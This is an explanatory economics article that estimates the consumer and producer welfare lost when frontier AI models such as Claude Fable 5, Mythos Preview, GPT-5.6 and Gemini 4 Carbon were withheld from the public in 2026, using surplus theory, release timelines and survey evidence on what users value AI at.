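# Estimating the economic welfare lost when frontier AI models are withheld from general use

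## Withheld models and how economists count a loss

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Developers usually sell such models to anyone who will pay, but in 2026 several of the strongest stayed closed to most people and firms, sometimes by the developer's choice and once by government order. People who would have used them had to use something weaker. Economists have a standard way to estimate this kind of loss. Hausman (1997), for instance, used it to calculate what consumers lost while regulators delayed cellular telephone service. The arithmetic is easy. An excluded user loses only the difference in value between the withheld model and the next best one available, and the usual mistake is to count the value of AI as a whole.

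### Frontier models and the ways to hold one back

A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable, so it can lose that status without changing. Legal definitions need a fixed threshold, and they differ on what to measure. California's SB 53, a state law on the safety of the largest models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A US executive order of June 2026 uses ability instead. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes the order's "covered frontier models" as those that reach a certain level of advanced cyber capability. Neither threshold is much use for measuring a loss, which depends on how far the withheld model exceeds the others that users can still get. A model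 above the California threshold may be ordinary two years later, and hardly anyone would suffer if its developer withdrew it.

A model is in general use, or "generally available", when anyone who accepts the developer's terms and pays the price can use it. Access usually comes with conditions. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model "safe for general use". Any customer could use it through the company's programming interface, at $10 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Ordinary subscribers were to have it on their plans for about two weeks, then buy usage credits to keep using it until the company had more computing capacity.

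Developers and governments have several ways to withhold a model, and they combine them. A company can use the model only for its own work. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) addresses this case by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use". A company can also give selected partners access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, treats that decision as an example of AI models becoming strategic assets.

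A government can also limit access to a model by country or nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Access later resumed.

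The last method is to release a model with some abilities blocked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Those requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. The company kept the same split in September, with Fable 5.1 open to all and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A Fable user whose biology question goes to Opus loses the difference between the two models on that question only. That loss is probably trivial for most people, but for a biologist it may be most of the model's value.

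All of these cases concern a finished model, which makes them easier to study than a halt to development. A withheld model has test scores, and often some early users and a price, whereas the models prevented by a halt never exist, so nobody can observe what they would have been worth. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a forum post of September 2026, asks how much benefit would be lost per unit of time if frontier training stopped or slowed, and its writer reports having seen no great analysis of the question.

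### What one user loses

Suppose a user values the strongest model at $50 a month and pays $20 for it. Her willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would give to have the model, is $50. Her consumer surplus is the $30 left after she has paid. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to estimate the costs of its regulations, uses the same idea in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024), where a consumer's net benefit is what she is willing to spend on a good beyond its market price. The $20 price is in the usual range. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found from credit and debit card records that nearly all paying users in the United States are on plans of $30 a month or less.

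When the developer withdraws the model, she can switch to the next-best model, meaning the strongest one she can still get. It is worth $40 a month to her and costs $15, so her surplus falls from $30 to $25, leaving her $5 a month worse off. Economists would call that $5 the incremental surplus of the withheld model, the part of its surplus that the next-best model does not supply.

Her loss therefore depends on her alternatives. If the next-best model were worth only $12 to her, she would not pay $15 for it, and she would lose the full $30. If a rival sold an equally good model for $20, she would lose nothing, however much she valued AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the corresponding point about risk, that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability.

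An estimate also depends on the comparison case, or what would have happened without the restriction (the EPA guidelines use the word "baseline"). This is fairly easy to establish for the June order, because customers were using both models that same day. It is harder for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it hoped to offer abilities of that level to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. If it would otherwise have launched the model to no one until the safeguards were ready, the partners gained a few months of access and the public lost nothing by their head start. The public lost those months if the alternative was an open launch in April. This choice alone can move the estimate from zero to a large number, and data on users can't settle it.

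Economists can measure a user's valuation by her WTP or by her willingness to accept (WTA), the least she would take to give up a good she already has. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, argue that WTA is the right measure for goods people possess. Nguyen explains on the project's web page, *What is generative AI worth?*, that WTA equals consumer surplus because someone who gives up a good also stops paying for it, so her answer is already net of the price. The user in the example would want $30 to go a month without any AI model, but only $5 to go without the strongest one, since she could switch to another. Both answers are correct, but a researcher who used the $30 answer to price the loss of the strongest model alone would overstate that loss by a factor of six.

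In practice, people tend to ask more to give something up (WTA) than they would pay to get it (WTP). EPA uses "willingness to pay" for both, which is fine for bookkeeping but hides a difference that matters for withheld models. WTP seems the natural measure for a model that was never released to the public, and WTA for one that people were using when it was withdrawn. The measured loss for the same model could therefore differ depending on whether the restriction came before or after launch.

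### Sellers, transfers and deadweight loss

Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus their cost of supplying. Suppose serving this user costs the developer of the strongest model $8 a month in computing, and serving her with the next-best model costs its seller $6.

| Per month | Withheld model | Next-best model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Price | $20 | $15 | $5 |
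| Consumer surplus | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| Cost of supplying | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| Producer surplus | $12 | $9 | $3 |
| Total surplus | $42 | $34 | $8 |

The developer of the withheld model loses $12 in profit, which is the figure its accountants would see. If a rival sells the next-best model, the rival gains $9, so sellers as a group lose only $3. Economists call the $9 that moves from one company to the other a transfer. EPA describes transfers as shifts of money or resources from one part of the economy to another. Transfers cancel when an analyst adds up everybody's gains and losses, as do the prices users pay. The total loss of $8 is the $10 of value the user misses, minus the $2 of computing that nobody had to spend.

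That $8 is a deadweight loss, value that no one receives because a worthwhile use did not happen. Such losses often occur alongside transfers, and separating the two takes some care. If the rival, with its strongest competitor gone, raises its price from $15 to $17, the user in the example pays $2 more and the rival receives it. Her own loss rises to $7 a month, but the total stays at $8. A second user, who values the rival's model at $16, stops buying at the new price. He loses $1 of surplus and the rival loses the $9 it was making on him, which adds $10 to the deadweight loss.

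A transfer can still matter a great deal to the people who gain or lose from it. It also counts as a loss if the analyst leaves out the welfare of those who gain. In the original example, if the rival is foreign and the analyst counts only the home country's welfare, the rival's $9 gain is excluded and the loss is $17 instead of $8.

### The basic equation

In words, the loss from withholding a model is the surplus that excluded users would have had with it, minus the surplus they have with the next-best model, summed over users and over time, plus the sellers' net loss, plus the benefits that third parties miss. In symbols:

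L = Σₜ Σᵢ (Wᵢₜ − Nᵢₜ) + S + X

Here i runs over the excluded users and t over the months of the restriction. W is a user's surplus with the withheld model, and N is the user's surplus with the best available alternative, which is zero for someone who uses none. S is the sellers' combined net loss. X is the missed benefit to outsiders, such as people whose software would have been safer if a security team had a better model. For the single user above, with no outsiders affected, the loss for one month is (30 − 25) + 3 + 0, or $8.

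Most people who cannot get a model would not have bought it anyway, so they add nothing to the first term. The number of people shut out is therefore a poor guide to the size of L. Firms also count as users, and their surplus is the extra profit from using the model. Adding a firm's productivity gain to its willingness to pay for the model counts the same money twice.

Each user's losses are added up until the restriction ends, or until an equally good model reaches her by another route, if that happens sooner. Commey treats that second date as random, with a constant chance of arrival at every moment. In the baseline version of the model, Commey assumes, without measuring it, that security defenders without special access wait about 1.43 years on average. A user who lost $5 a month for that long would lose about $86 in all. In practice, the monthly loss changes because the next-best model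 also improves, and economists discount later benefits.

X includes only the benefits that outsiders miss. Economists call any cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and a frontier model can also have harmful ones, for instance if some buyers use it to break into other people's computers. Deciding whether to withhold a model means weighing the loss L against the harm that withholding avoids, so the size of L alone does not show whether a restriction was right.

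### Why GDP misses most of it

Governments already publish gross domestic product (GDP), but it is a poor measure of the loss because it adds up what people pay, while surplus is the value they get beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that most consumers pay little or nothing for generative AI, so market transactions capture only a small share of its value. Egan and colleagues put the share of US consumers paying for at least one major service in April 2026 at about 2.9 percent.

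Changes in consumer spending don't measure the user's loss, as different prices in the example show. If both models were free, she would lose $10 a month when the better one was withheld, but consumer spending would not change. If instead the next-best model cost $25, spending would rise by $5 while she lost $15.

According to the UN Statistics Division's *Free products in the core SNA and satellite accounts*, some national accountants hold that GDP leaves out free digital services, while others hold that it already includes them indirectly. The second view rests partly on bundling. When a company gives away a basic service and recovers the cost through a paid one, the price of the paid service, which GDP records, covers both. An IMF outline of the new international accounting standard takes this view of free products bundled with paid ones. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*,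 a 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, instead adds free content to output by treating it as one half of a barter. This raises average US growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The adjustment corrects the measure of output but does not measure the surplus, which is what an excluded user loses.

GDP captures the gains from AI at work better than the gains to consumers. When a firm produces more because it has a better model, the extra output should in principle appear in the accounts, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that measured productivity tends to lag well behind the adoption of a new general-purpose technology. A restriction of a few weeks could end before any effect appeared in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also propose an alternative measure, GDP-B, which adds consumers' benefits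 to GDP and so addresses the first term of the equation. They state that their estimate for generative AI leaves out producer surplus and externalities, so S and X need separate evidence.

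## Who loses access, for how long, and what they can use instead

The loss equation compares what each excluded user has with what she would otherwise have had. Any estimate therefore depends on who lost the model, for how many days, and how much better it was than what they could still use. The developers' pages give most of the dates for 2026. What would have happened without the restriction is much harder to establish, and the assumption made about it can affect the estimate more than the dates do.

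### The cases

Staged release, in which a developer opens a model to a small group first and to everyone later, goes back at least to 2019. That February, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in steps, and published the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

Claude Mythos Preview is the longest case of restricted access in 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, eight other partners and more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so these users paid little or nothing at first. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare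 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Everyone else waited until 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 opened to the public.

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it on the orders of the US Commerce Department. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it. Anthropic cut off every customer, not only the foreign nationals named in the order, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of government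 measures, lists the same start and end dates for the order.

Before the Anthropic case had closed, two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). The general release followed on 9 July, after what chief executive Sam Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

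Google also staged a release. On 28 October, it made Gemini 4 Carbon available to what it called a subset of cyber defenders. It planned to widen the group through its Fairwind program, which has more than 650 partners, but gave no date for anyone else (KIberblick, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). The wider rollout began 13 days later, on 10 November, and included businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026). After that, price kept most other people from using the model.

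| Model | Closed to the public | Days | Who kept access | Strongest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June | 63 | About 50 organizations, then about 200 from 2 June | Claude Opus 4.6, later Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | No customers | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | About 20 approved companies | Claude Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 from 1 July |
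| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October to 10 November | 13 | Selected cyber defenders | Claude Opus 5.5 |

### Different users, different dates

The day counts in the table are for an ordinary paying customer. Customers who use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer and got Fable 5 back a little after 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Security researchers outside Anthropic's partner program are a more serious exception. Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so these researchers still could not use the abilities that set Mythos Preview apart after 9 June. On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded verification program through which qualifying security teams can apply for its most capable models, with fewer requests blocked. Researchers with no earlier way to get access had waited 182 days, almost three times the figure in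 the table.

Subscribers to Anthropic's monthly plans, however, may have lost very little. Their plans were to include Fable 5 for only 14 days, from 9 to 22 June, and they got four of those days, the last one cut short. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again for up to half of their weekly usage limits and later extended the offer to 12 July, which gave them 12 more days. A subscriber who would never have bought usage credits therefore got 16 days of Fable 5 instead of 14, though with a lower usage limit and most of them about 18 days late. Anthropic had also said it might extend the June period if it had the computing capacity, so these subscribers would otherwise have had at least 14 days. Even so, counting 19 lost days for every subscriber would badly overstate the loss.

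A developer who paid by the token got no such replacement. She could still postpone some of her work until July, and her loss on that work was the harm from the delay, not the work's full value.

### What excluded users had instead

An excluded user's next-best model can come from any seller. In June it happened to be the developer's own second best, Claude Opus 4.8, which the shutdown did not affect. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 led the next-best model, Opus 4.8, by four points on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, compiles the index from several test results.

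Carbon's closest substitutes seem to have come from other companies. An analyst who looked only at Google's products would compare it with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous top model, which had been open since 13 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Carbon scored 59 on a later version of the same index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On one test of software engineering, Astra scored 65.5 percent and Carbon 61.2. A programmer who could not get Carbon for 13 days but was willing to switch companies may have lost nothing.

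Average scores can hide large differences between tasks. Carbon led three outside cybersecurity tests, which Google ran with the guardrails off, so the gap was probably widest for security teams, some of which had access. By contrast, biologists lost almost nothing on most biology and chemistry requests when Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June, because Anthropic's classifiers were already sending those requests to Opus 4.8. Their loss on those requests came from Anthropic's earlier decision to launch Fable 5 with the filters on.

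The substitute also changes while a restriction is in force. When OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June, Fable 5 was still unavailable, and most people's best alternative to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Sol scored 88.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*. Fable 5 scored 84.3, so its return on 1 July cut the gap from 9.9 points to 4.5 without any change in OpenAI's policy. The gap may have closed completely for some users, since Axios quoted an investor who had found Fable better on almost every task he tried.

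The comparison should also include price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A customer who would have been equally happy with either model still lost money by having to use Fable, unless it needed far fewer tokens to do the same job.

The June directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic wrote that its other models would remain available. If those included Mythos Preview, Anthropic's security partners could go back to it. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and much cheaper, so the partners may have lost less ability than ordinary customers did, even though they had the most powerful model.

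### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once its developer has published it, neither the developer nor a government can easily take it back. So when an open-weight model as good as a withheld one appears, excluded users no longer lose much from the restriction, apart from the trouble and expense of running the substitute. The usual delay before such a model appears sets a rough upper limit on how long withholding one model can have much effect.

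In late 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a combined index of model ability, it found an average lag of around three months. Because the methods differ, the two figures don't show that the lag shrank by three quarters. Both also date from before Mythos Preview, and neither is specific to cybersecurity, the ability behind most of the 2026 restrictions. Three to twelve months is a fair range to use in an estimate, though the lower end is somewhat doubtful.

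One reason for the suspicion is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so a lag that Epoch measured on publicly available models probably underestimates the lag for a withheld one.

On 2 June Anthropic made a forecast in the same range, expecting many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. At least one closed rival was quicker. On 26 June, 80 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third of the output tokens. The public could not necessarily do with Sol what Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, because OpenAI released Sol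 with filters meant to stop offensive use.

An open-weight model can match a frontier model on a narrow task well before it does so in general. The June directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave the same task to weaker models. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the one working exploit, as did Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran this test while disputing the directive, but other researchers could repeat it.

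None of the 2026 closures in the table lasted long enough for the open-weight lag to matter. The longest was about two months, and each ended because a developer or a government reopened the model. The lag matters for a restriction with no end date. If the user in the earlier example loses $5 a month, she loses $15 in total if an equal open-weight model arrives after three months, and $60 if it arrives after twelve. If none arrived, her loss would keep growing by $5 a month indefinitely.

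This limit applies to withholding one model, not to withholding every new one. Suppose a government keeps each frontier model closed permanently and open-weight models stay six months behind. An excluded user gets the equivalent of today's best model in six months, but by then there is a better one she can't use. She stays six months behind for as long as the policy lasts, and loses the value of that gap every month.

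### Choosing the comparison case

An analyst first has to decide when the model would have opened without the restriction. The developer's earlier plans are better evidence than its later statements, since by then it usually has a grievance or a decision to defend. Fable 5 was already on sale, but it is less clear when GPT-5.6 would have opened. According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. If OpenAI would have opened the model to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed public access by 13 days. If it would have taken two weeks over the launch anyway, the public's loss is close to zero and falls only on customers who would have been in a larger first group.

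The preview may have shortened the public's wait. OpenAI called it the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, and chose it two weeks after a Commerce Department order had taken Anthropic's best models off the market. If OpenAI would have faced a similar order for refusing to cooperate, the public could have waited longer than 13 days. Nobody outside the negotiations can rule this out, so 13 days is better read as the maximum delay the preview caused.

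The same difficulty applies even more to Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with such abilities. A week later it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. If the first statement was accurate, a safe launch was not possible in April, and the 63 days are counted from an unsafe launch that the company had ruled out.

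The comparison case should also use the model people would have got without the restrictions. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Part of the order's effect therefore outlasted the order, and an estimate that stops on 1 July leaves it out. Altman said the company also made many changes to GPT-5.6 after its talks with the government, some of which may have improved it.

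Americans lost Fable 5 in June although the order did not cover them. They would have kept the model without the order, so an estimate of the loss it caused should include theirs. An estimate for a similar order in the future should count only foreign users, because developers may have nationality checks ready by then.

When a government restricts several companies' models at once, it needs a single joint estimate of the loss. Suppose two companies sell equally good top models, and a user gets $30 a month of surplus from either one and $25 from the next best model. If one top model is withdrawn, she switches to the other and loses nothing, but if both are withdrawn, she loses $5 a month. Adding separate estimates for the two withdrawals gives the wrong total. The sum is $0 if each estimate assumes the other model is still available, and $10 if each assumes it isn't. Restrictions overlapped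 in this way between 26 June and 1 July, when neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was open to the public.

Finally, a model withheld from the public usually still has some users. Anthropic had spent weeks before the April announcement using Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The maintainers have fixed that flaw, so people who run OpenBSD are safer without having used the model. By early June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The welfare loss includes only the benefits to outsiders that the restriction prevented, so it excludes the benefits of this work. The prevented benefits may be smaller than they look because, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find. If thousands more security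 teams had been given access in April, they would have found many more flaws without necessarily getting many more of them fixed.

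## What consumers say AI tools are worth to them

To estimate a welfare loss, an analyst needs to know what access was worth in dollars, as well as how long the loss lasted and who bore it. Most people pay nothing for AI tools, so economists have asked users directly what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the consumer surplus from AI chatbots in the United States was $172 billion a year as of March 2026. That estimate covers all AI tools together, and a minority of users accounts for most of it.

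### One question and seven prices

The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, using quotas to match the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They turned away anyone who had never used generative AI. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 users from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

Each respondent was asked only once whether they would give up all AI tools (such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot) for the next month in return for a stated sum. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. One answer is a poor measure of what AI tools are worth to that person, because someone who turns down $50 might want $51 or $5,000. With many respondents, though, the share who accept each sum gives a demand curve. Because the sums are assigned at random, the people offered $50 should resemble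 the people offered $200, so any large difference in the share who accept comes from the price.

The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, known as a logit, to the answers:

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here p is the offer, and Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The data determine α and β, and β measures how fast acceptance rises with the offer. Λ equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero, so half of users accept at p = exp(−α/β). That is the median WTA. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

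mean WTA = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp

This formula adds up users' valuations one dollar at a time. If 29 percent of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the average.

To estimate the national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. They took the number of users from a separate survey, which found that 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2025. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with the median.

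| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly total from the mean | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |
| Yearly total from the median | $4.0 billion | $15.9 billion |

The total calculated from the mean valuation rose by about $56 billion between the two surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain on their project page how they split such a change. Higher valuations among the original number of users account for $31.4 billion, extra users at the old valuation for $19.5 billion, and the increase in valuation applied to the extra users for the remaining $5.3 billion.

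A third survey, in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion even though individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6 percent in four months. Frontier models improved a lot over that period. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and opened Fable 5 to the public in June. Valuations would probably have risen if most people cared much about having the strongest model. This is weak evidence that they don't, because newcomers with less use for AI may have lowered the average, and two samples of 2,000 people can differ by chance.

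The researchers use the surveys to calculate GDP-B, their broader version of GDP. GDP-B growth depends on the change in surplus, so AI tools would add about $56 billion between the first two surveys, or roughly 0.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The researchers also compare the surplus with the roughly $14.2 billion that AI companies earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, and conclude that users keep most of the gains. The gap between surplus and revenue is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because almost half of the respondents used AI for work and the $14.2 billion excludes what firms pay for AI tools.

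### How few users hold the value

If every user had the median valuation, the March total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is still the right average to use because the total loss includes the losses of the heaviest users, but using it makes the result depend on a small part of the sample.

The fitted curve, recovered from the published mean and median, has a β of about 0.41. On that curve, 29 percent of users would refuse $100 a month, and they hold more than 90 percent of the measured surplus. The evidence for the highest valuations comes from very few people. If the seven offers went to equal numbers of respondents, about 273 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 of them (12 percent) refused it. The method counts each refusal of that offer as a valuation of $500, so each additional percentage point of users who refuse it adds $5 to the mean and about $7 billion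 to the yearly total. With a sample of 273, the refusal rate could easily be off by four points.

The choice of $500 as the highest offer matters just as much. When β is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the fitted curve has no finite mean without a cap. With the same curve, a cap of $100 gives a yearly total of about $53 billion, and a cap of $1,000 gives about $279 billion. The researchers call their cap conservative, which is fair if the people who refused $500 would have held out for more. But under the fitted curve, between 17 and 18 percent of users would refuse $500, compared with 12 percent in the survey. The curve therefore overstates refusals at the high offers, which account for most of the total.

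Some of those refusals are easy to believe. A freelance programmer who would lose several days' pay without AI should turn down $500. But a respondent who dislikes the question, or doubts that the offer is real, also refuses, and a single yes-or-no question can't distinguish that refusal from the programmer's.

The paper also gives two medians for 2025, about $3.40 in the abstract and results table and $2.27 in two places in the text. The median therefore rose either 3.4-fold or fivefold by March 2026, depending on which figure is used. The discrepancy doesn't affect the total, which is based on the mean. An earlier survey of 502 people, in December 2024, found a median of 52 cents a month. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put Americans' surplus from generative AI in 2024 at roughly $97 billion. At 52 cents a month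 for each of some 95 million users, it would have been $0.6 billion.

The highest valuations matter most when estimating the loss from withheld models. Regular users have a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users, the largest difference the researchers found. Regular users also seem the most likely to want the strongest model, so withholding it may mainly affect the people whose valuations the survey measures least well.

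### Reasons to doubt the answers

No respondent received money or lost access. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and it usually raises stated values. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey. If so, the growth in valuations is more reliable than their level, but estimating the welfare loss requires the level.

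The sample may also contain too many enthusiasts because, as the researchers note, people who answer online surveys tend to be at ease with digital tools. A quarter of the respondents said they had a paid AI subscription, but card records reported by Egan and colleagues show about 2.9 percent of US consumers paying for a major service. That would be around 5 percent of users if 56 percent of people use AI. The survey counted subscriptions that an employer pays for, which must explain part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

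Other factors push the estimate down. The count of users excludes people over 64, and respondents may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service when they imagine a month without AI.

The question covers one month, and the loss from going without AI for a year may be more than twelve times as large. A month is about the right length for the 2026 closures, which lasted between 13 and 63 days, but the monthly figure is probably too low for a restriction with no end date. The question also measures willingness to accept (WTA), so it would probably overstate the loss from a model that never launched.

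### Studies with real money

Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by making the choice real for at least some respondents. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), for example, respondents see a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month and mark each one as acceptable or not. The researchers then select one respondent in 150, pick a row of the list at random, and pay that person to deactivate if she accepted the offer in that row. She has no reason to exaggerate, because if she claims to need $100 when she would take $50, she could miss an offer she wanted. The method also works on a large scale. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports a deactivation experiment with real incentives on 53,083 Facebook users.

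The same idea works for willingness to pay. A participant names the most she would pay, the researchers set a price without regard to her bid, and she buys at that price if her bid is high enough. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this procedure for weekly subscriptions to four AI models, setting the price at the cost of providing the service. The incentive to bid truthfully depends on the researchers carrying out the purchases. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people bid up to $15 for premium access to their preferred model. They bid $6.70 on average, and 12.8 percent bid nothing. But Karim never carried out the purchases and treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

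Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, did use real incentives. They asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, which retails for $60, for their child's education. Parents who bid more than a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. Average bids ranged from roughly $18 to $29, or $6 to $10 a month, depending on how many other teenagers parents were told to assume were using AI. Even the highest average was less than half the retail price. The bids measure something narrower than the Stanford surveys do, since a family without the premium plan can still use a free one.

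Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a real loss of access in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who would go without AI for $40 a week, so at least 37 percent of those screened would accept about $173 a month. On the Stanford curve, about three quarters of users would accept that much. The screening also excluded people for other reasons, such as using a browser other than Chrome, so the two figures are compatible but don't confirm each other.

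The researchers then randomly assigned 625 participants to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. People in the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying. Of the 263 who finished, 49 (almost a fifth) used AI anyway. The two groups reported no significant difference in time spent working, but people can work the same hours and get less done, so the loss may not have been small. Everybody in the study had already agreed to the price, so the study excludes people unwilling to accept it, who account for most of the Stanford total.

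### Time freed at home

Researchers can also observe what people do when they get AI instead of asking them what it is worth. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to help sort 160,000 websites into three categories: productive (search, shopping, education, job hunting), leisure and mixed.

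Comparing households that took up ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT did not cause the extra time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a household adopts ChatGPT but should not affect its browsing in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing that went to sites where ChatGPT can handle at least four of the five main activities. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Because the 2021 browsing took place before ChatGPT existed, later events in the household can't have influenced it.

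The researchers compared each household's browsing in 2022 and 2024. ChatGPT raised time on leisure sites about 4.5-fold and left time on productive sites unchanged. But households mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks. In the half hours when they visited it, about 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites.

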